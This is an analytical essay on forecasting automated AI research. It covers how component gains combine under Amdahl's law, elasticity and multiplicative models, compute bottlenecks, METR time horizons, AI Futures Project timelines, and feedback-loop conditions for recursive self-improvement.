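A laboratory can also reassign its staff. Suppose eight people write code and analyse results while two design experiments, and the first eight become ten times as fast. If nobody changes jobs, the laboratory finishes no more projects than before, because the two designers still produce the same number of designs. If the others can help with design, it finishes 3.6 times as many projects. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of an automating economy, includes both extremes, with displaced workers either moving smoothly to the remaining tasks or leaving the labour force.

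The gain can be larger if doing more of one research task partly makes up for doing less of another. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) calculates the gain for a team with a fixed budget. In his main example, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and tasks that take a third of the budget become infinitely productive. Research would go 1.5 times as fast if spending on the other tasks stayed the same. Moving the freed money to the other tasks multiplies the speed by another 1.5, to 2.25 times the original.

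The table applies the same reasoning to a case in which steps that used 80% of the budget become free.

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest speedup if nothing moves | Highest speedup if people and money move |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.61 | 12 | 62 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The middle column is (1/h)^(σ/(1 − σ)) and the last column is (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)), where h is the share of the budget that the unimproved steps used and σ is the elasticity. The familiar ceiling of five therefore holds only under particular assumptions. Moving money to an unimproved step also doesn't always speed it up. A laboratory can buy more processors to shorten a training run, but spending more won't make mice age faster.

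Benjamin Jones cites elasticity estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Their median is about 0.5, but they come from differences between people on a team, not between people and machines. As historical evidence, he says his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) uses the same example and adds that people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

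In Benjamin Jones's model, how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. He starts from a case where machines do half of all research tasks and account for a third of the budget. If infinitely capable AI then automates a quarter of the tasks that people still do, research goes at most 4 times as fast, and if it automates 90% of them, research goes at most 225 times as fast.

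Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed list of steps, but researchers do more of a step when it becomes faster. If an analysis that took two hours now takes ten minutes, a researcher may run twelve analyses instead of one. The project takes as long as before, but the result is better tested. Twelve analyses would once have taken 24 hours, but counting the difference as 22 hours saved would be wrong because she would never have run the other eleven at the old speed.

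Researchers may also redesign the method. If writing code takes almost no effort but training runs stay expensive, a team can replace one large run with many small pilot experiments and test only the best idea at full scale. Researchers may even choose different projects. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which automating more research tasks can first lead firms to attempt more radical innovations. Past a certain point in the model, firms return to incremental innovations because competitors would replace a radical one too soon for it to be profitable.

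### O-ring automation

When a machine takes over some tasks, the remaining work can also get better, because the worker has more time for it. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) models this with a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, whose qualities are multiplied together as in Kremer's function.

In a made-up example, a researcher codes, analyses and writes, and the quality of each task equals the share of her time she gives it. A perfect project is worth $1,000. A machine can do the coding or the writing at a quality of 0.5, for $100 per task.

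| Tasks the machine does | Product of the three qualities | Value of the project | Value minus machine cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 | $37 | $37 |
| Coding | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 | $125 | $25 |
| Coding and writing | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 | $250 | $50 |

Automating both tasks is worth the price, but automating only the coding isn't. The researcher would do better without the machine if its quality were 0.48, but she would hand over both tasks at once if it were 0.49. Gans and Goldfarb describe this kind of bundling, in which adoption jumps even though machine quality improves smoothly. A free coding machine would be useful even at a quality of 0.3, slightly below her own, because the extra time for analysis and writing would double the project's value to $75.

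Gans and Goldfarb also find that partial automation can raise workers' income, because better machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. They conclude that indices that add up how much of a job AI could do will overstate how many people it displaces. These results come from an economic model. My example also generously assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, when twice the time rarely makes work twice as good.

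Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also multiply the components together. Their formula for scientific productivity is the product of productivity in generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. Any stage can then hold back the rest, but there is no ceiling on the gain from improving just one. If testing alone becomes ten times as productive, so does science as a whole. This makes sense if each number is a yield, such as good designs per idea, but not if it measures hours of work, where Amdahl's law applies.

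### Weak links in a growing economy

Charles Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) applies the weak-link argument to the whole American economy. In the model, people or machines can do each task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Automation speeds up both the production of goods and the discovery of new ideas, which then lead to more automation.

Their historical estimates show why the range of automated tasks matters. On individual tasks, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. But if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, then even with the same improvements in machines, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth through 2023.

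If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates, but income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This shows how much the outcome depends on the last few tasks, though infinite income isn't a literal forecast.

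Jones and Tonetti's numbers are preliminary. The gain after 40 years is 13% in the current version of their paper, but 19% in the earlier version that Agrawal and colleagues quote. They also asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones present the work, expects automation to arrive earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects a growth rate of at least 30% by 2040.

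AI research could speed up quickly even if the whole economy speeds up slowly, because it doesn't depend on work like teaching kindergarten or wiring houses. Benjamin Jones expects the largest gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and smaller gains where experiments take up much of the work. AI research has features of both, since its ideas are written as software but testing them requires experiments that use computing power.

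### Can more researchers replace computing power?

If AI supplies unlimited research labour while the supply of chips stays fixed, progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power ("compute"). Suppose the two count equally and labour becomes 100 times as plentiful. At an elasticity of 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. At 0.5, it doesn't quite double. There are plausible arguments for both. More labour could mean better-chosen experiments that need less compute, but running those experiments still takes some compute.

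In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by using much more compute per person.

| What the company combines with labour | Estimated elasticity | Interpretation |
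|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | Strong substitutes |
| Experiments near the size of its largest models | −0.10 | Close to perfect complements |

(A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

The two results differ because the largest models grew so quickly. Although a unit of compute became cheaper, the price of an experiment at close to full scale rose faster than wages.

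The data aren't enough to determine which result is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it makes the number of possible full-scale experiments constant. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". A forecaster who treats either number as the known elasticity of AI research largely determines the forecast by that choice.

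### A shrinking share of human-only tasks

The ceilings so far assume a fixed set of unimproved tasks. In Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of AI research tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. With an elasticity of 0.61, Tadepalli's main value, each halving of that share raises the ceiling on research output nearly sixfold, because all the researchers can concentrate on the remaining tasks.

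Reaching the ceiling takes a large supply of AI labour. If the compute for running AI systems is fixed, automating more tasks leaves less for each one. AI systems therefore also have to become more efficient, doing more work per unit of compute. Tadepalli shows that AI progress can keep accelerating with fixed compute and a fixed number of researchers only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

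Tadepalli estimates how fast the human-only share shrinks by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's suite. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. In the model, both the ceiling and efficiency must then at least double with each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the central estimate, the ceiling rises about 11-fold, far more than required, but efficiency rises only 2.1-fold, just above the requirement.

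The inputs are very uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli points out that this is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the ranges only span the published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws.

I would trust the result for capability less than the numbers alone would justify, because it assumes that a system can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. An agent may fail at a decision that takes a person ten minutes, such as whether to abandon a method, yet succeed at a day of coding. If many human-only tasks are short judgements, longer horizons won't automate them at the estimated rate. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

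### From code written to software used

Software development gives some evidence of how much improving one component raises final output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

A developer saves changes in small bundles called commits, then asks colleagues to review a larger set of changes in a pull request. A release is a packaged version for users. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

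| Output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the work people still have to do, which is reviewing the code and managing the releases. Their production model fits the pattern with an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of AI at one stage and human effort at the next. Under Amdahl's law, there would be 1.3 times as many releases if 23% of the work behind a release took no time and the rest took as long as before.

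Software use grew even less. In four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate overall increase in new apps. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

Human bottlenecks may not explain the whole decline. An AI tool can write long-winded code or split the same change into more commits, which inflates the early measures without producing extra progress that reviewers could delay. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, though Demirer and colleagues matched them on earlier activity and found no sign that trends diverged before adoption. Most of the data come from public projects, so the study provides little evidence about software that companies build for internal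 use.

The elasticity of 0.25 is for software, and the figure for research could be higher or lower. A research team doesn't need thousands of users to adopt its result, so it may avoid the last part of the decline. But someone still has to work out whether a finished experiment's result is true, while a program that passes its tests is often ready to release. If AI produces 2.8 times as many experiments and people check them no faster, the number of trustworthy findings may hardly change.

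## Forecasting full automation from component gains

Suppose a project has six stages and a system succeeds at each at the same rate. As that rate improves, the forecast for whole projects depends on the rule used to combine the stage success rates.

| Success rate at each stage | Average or minimum | Product | Product if one stage stays at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
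| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Under the multiplicative model, raising the success rate of every stage in a six-stage project from 0.70 to 0.80 adds 14 percentage points to the whole-project rate, and raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 27. Slow progress on whole projects can therefore precede a fast rise. The rise comes later if projects have more stages. With 20 stages, the whole-project rate is 0.01 when each stage's rate is 0.80, 0.12 at 0.90 and 0.36 at 0.95.

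A plateau in one component can stop the rise. In the last column, the stuck stage caps the whole-project rate at 0.70, however good the other five become. A test of 40 projects couldn't distinguish 0.26 from 0.23, so whole-project scores would give little early warning. Component scores would clearly show which stage is stuck, so they are useful to forecasters even though they are a poor guide to how many projects a system can finish today.

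The forecast also depends on what counts as automation. To finish half of its projects, the system needs a success rate of 0.89 at each stage. To finish nine tenths, it needs 0.98, which cuts the failure rate at each stage to about a sixth. If failure rates halve every year, these two milestones are more than two and a half years apart.

### Four premises

Predicting automated research from higher component scores requires four assumptions: the list of components is complete, the tests match real work, the rule for combining the scores is known, and integration improves along with the components.

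The evidence that the lists are incomplete is fairly strong. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents failed at decisions that most lists omit, such as when to abandon an approach. In Owen's interviews, researchers considered high-level planning hard to automate and crucial to a project's productivity, although it takes up little of their time. Two of the eight stressed the importance of organising training across many machines, but nobody proposed a concrete test of it.

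Testers are filling some of these gaps. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 was about as good as human experts on tests of *research taste*, roughly the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Those tests used tasks with checkable answers, and it is unknown whether the result carries over to questions without them.

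Tests match real work unevenly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews results that AI developers have published about their own models. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. OpenAI also reported that, in real work, GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that the smaller model's 81-page system card, the document that describes its abilities and risks, doesn't mention Sol's contribution.

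Nobody knows how component success rates combine in research. Multiplying them roughly predicts how many AstaBench projects agents finish, but on ARE-bench the best model passed more than twice as many runs as multiplication predicts. If all six component rates are 0.90, the whole-project rate could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90, depending on how the failures are spread across projects.

The recent trend in integration is encouraging. Ai2 found that between August 2025 and April 2026, the top AstaBench scores rose substantially on end-to-end discovery and code, but only moderately on literature and data analysis. So whole-project ability can improve faster than some of its components. However, this improvement may require training on whole projects, since training on single problems barely helped with the *R-HORIZON* chains. Developers can probably provide that training where a program can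 score the result, but providing it for open-ended research is harder.

If one of these premises is false, the forecast isn't necessarily wrong, but the date is likely to be too early.

### Extrapolating the speedup of coding

Forecasters can avoid some of these premises by extrapolating a broader measure than a component score. The AI Futures Project used to extrapolate METR's time horizon to predict an *Automated Coder*, an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear what time horizon such a system would need. Their August model therefore gives the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and less to time horizons and revenue.

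In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in about May 2028. Other values the forecasters discuss give very different dates.

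| Current uplift | Doubling time | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 5 months | 44 months |
| 2, Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | 21 months |
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 3.5 months | 9 months |

This extrapolation has a combining rule built into it. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the coding and does it in no time, while the rest takes as long as before. Amdahl's law then gives

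uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f)

The right-hand side is the ratio of automated work to remaining work. An uplift of 2 means that AI does half of the coding, and an uplift of 20 means that it does 95%. Exponential growth therefore requires the ratio to keep doubling at regular intervals, with no plateau on the harder tasks.

In the full model, coding tasks vary in difficulty, the automated share follows an S-shaped curve, and AI has to be able to do the full range of tasks before the milestone is reached. The hardest coding tasks therefore largely determine the date, much as they would in a weakest-link model. Research taste enters separately, mainly after coding is automated.

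The model has no term for integration, so the forecasters use their judgement to adjust for integration problems. Halstead gives a 25% chance that an unmodelled bottleneck would make it take at least six months to get from an Automated Coder to an AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work. His reason is that real AI research has "many more steps and interacting stages" than the model. He also suggests that the uplift trend could slow if AI systems' "epistemics and alignment" improve more slowly than their technical skill.

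All three methods give similar dates for an Automated Coder, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. This agreement is only weak evidence that the date is right, because the same people chose the inputs to all three.

### The November update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most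 bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

Others who accept METR's finding are more cautious about the date. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

METR's estimate covers the output of a whole company, so it doesn't depend on a list of components or a combining rule. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evidence includes a doubling of Anthropic's pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number. If AI research agents are especially good at improving what benchmarks measure, the index will overstate how much they speed up other research.

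Fully automating half of the work would be enough to double its speed, so a twofold speedup doesn't show that AI can do every part of it. METR reportedly saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks from the public report. Outsiders would need that analysis to judge whether a plateau is near.

### Feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues address a different question: could AI progress keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power? More capable models help find better algorithms, which make the next models more capable. The strength of each link in this loop is an elasticity, here meaning the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength, and adding the strengths of all the loops gives the total. Progress accelerates by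 itself if the total exceeds 1. After some rearrangement, the condition is

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The *return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year. When capability is measured on the ECI scale, the last term is about 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

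Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when the measured benefit of AI for engineers was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. That works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

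Small changes in the inputs reverse this conclusion. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still only triple, the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% they calculate. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

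Multiplying elasticities follows from the chain rule in calculus, so unlike multiplying success rates, it doesn't require any assumption about how research skills combine. The effect of how they combine is included in the middle term, which Cunningham and colleagues hope to measure directly because they don't think anyone knows the function behind it.

They do model one kind of bottleneck explicitly. Suppose training needs two processes and AI helps improve only one of them. If the computing costs of the two processes add up, overall efficiency A depends on their separate efficiencies:

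1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both efficiencies start at 1 and AI improves the second tenfold, overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even an infinite improvement would only double it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other process. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, so a spurt could look like the beginning of full automation.

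The forecasts therefore make quite different assumptions about the parts of research.

| Forecast | Main quantity | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, simple version | Speedup of coding | Task times add up, and automation continues smoothly through the hardest tasks |
| AI Futures Project, full model | Speedup of coding, time horizon and revenue | AI has to master the full range of coding tasks |
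| Cunningham and colleagues | Research effort gained per unit of capability | Left open in the main model |
| Tadepalli | Share of tasks automated, and efficiency at them | Tasks are complements, and the slower kind of progress sets the long-run pace |

### The laboratories' whole-task measures

AI companies have begun to publish measures of larger pieces of work. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours needed human intervention.

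That last figure matters a great deal for forecasting full automation. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of such tasks and people intervene in 55% of those successes. The agents then succeed without help at only 36% of the tasks. Some of the interventions may have been unnecessary, so the success rate could be higher than 36% if nobody intervened. To measure that rate, OpenAI would have to let a random sample of agents work without intervention.

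Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the raters could have the same blind spots as the models that did it. Because the index measures a share of work, it also doesn't show how many projects Claude could finish if people stopped doing the other 74%.

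The multiplicative model predicts a rise this fast when many component skills improve together. The rise could also reflect greater willingness to delegate, or many pieces of work crossing the line between two rating categories at about the same time. If the ratio of Claude-led work to other work grew by the same factor over the next six months, the share of work led by Claude would pass 90% by February 2027. This assumes the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over.

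Other company statistics are further from measuring whole projects. Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code merged per engineer per day. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Both figures show heavy use of AI, but neither measures how many sound findings result.

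### Errors in both directions

Component scores have overstated AI's ability to complete whole projects. In 2025, the best agents finished almost none of AstaBench's hardest projects, so a forecaster who treated the step completion rate on those projects as the share of research that AI could do would have been badly wrong.

Forecasters have also underestimated how fast scores improve. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Another example may be a researcher in Owen's 2024 interviews who called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% within five years an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, technical workers in a METR survey reported working 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Self-reports tend to be too high, though, and a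 METR study of actual work found gains of only 4% to 20%, although METR considers that range an underestimate.

The same forecaster can make opposite errors in successive years. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the very fast progress he had thought plausible for that year, which could have brought METR's time horizon to eight hours by then, hadn't happened. Progress had been only somewhat faster than before. For 2026, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi, but METR then estimated a much larger acceleration at Anthropic.

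In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, with the speedup of research among the measures furthest behind. In November, it put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Research at Anthropic probably didn't change that much in three months, but METR had obtained better access to the evidence.

Under the multiplicative model, a forecaster can overestimate present ability and also underestimate future progress. At a component rate of 0.80, a system can finish only 0.26 of projects, so treating the component rate as the share of projects it can finish greatly overestimates its ability. If that share has risen from 0.12 to 0.26, expecting another gain of the same size is too pessimistic, unless a component has reached a plateau. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, so adding a few years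 to every forecast won't correct for both.

### Better measurements

Forecasters need step-level and whole-project scores from the same projects, with the same model and scaffold. They also need several runs of each project to tell hard projects from unlucky runs.

Substitution experiments would then show where improvement matters. If replacing an agent's research plans with expert plans doubles the full completion rate, better planning could produce a fast rise. Within a company, Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of research labour and computing power, possibly with AI agents as the labour. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

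Companies already have much of the information about how people help AI agents with research. For each project, they could log every intervention, how long it took, and whether the person fixed a technical fault, chose a new direction or rejected a wrong conclusion. Withholding help at random in some low-stakes projects would show which interventions the agents needed. Human time per sound result would be more informative than the share of work that an AI system leads, because an agent that does 95% of the work may still need a person at the step that decides whether the project succeeds.

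These data could also be used to test the forecasting method directly. Forecasters could choose a combining rule using one generation of models, then predict the next generation's full completion rate from its component scores before anyone runs the whole projects. If five components reach 0.90 and one stays at 0.70, the multiplicative model predicts a rate of 0.41. If all six reach 0.90, it predicts 0.53. About 140 projects would be enough to distinguish these two rates.
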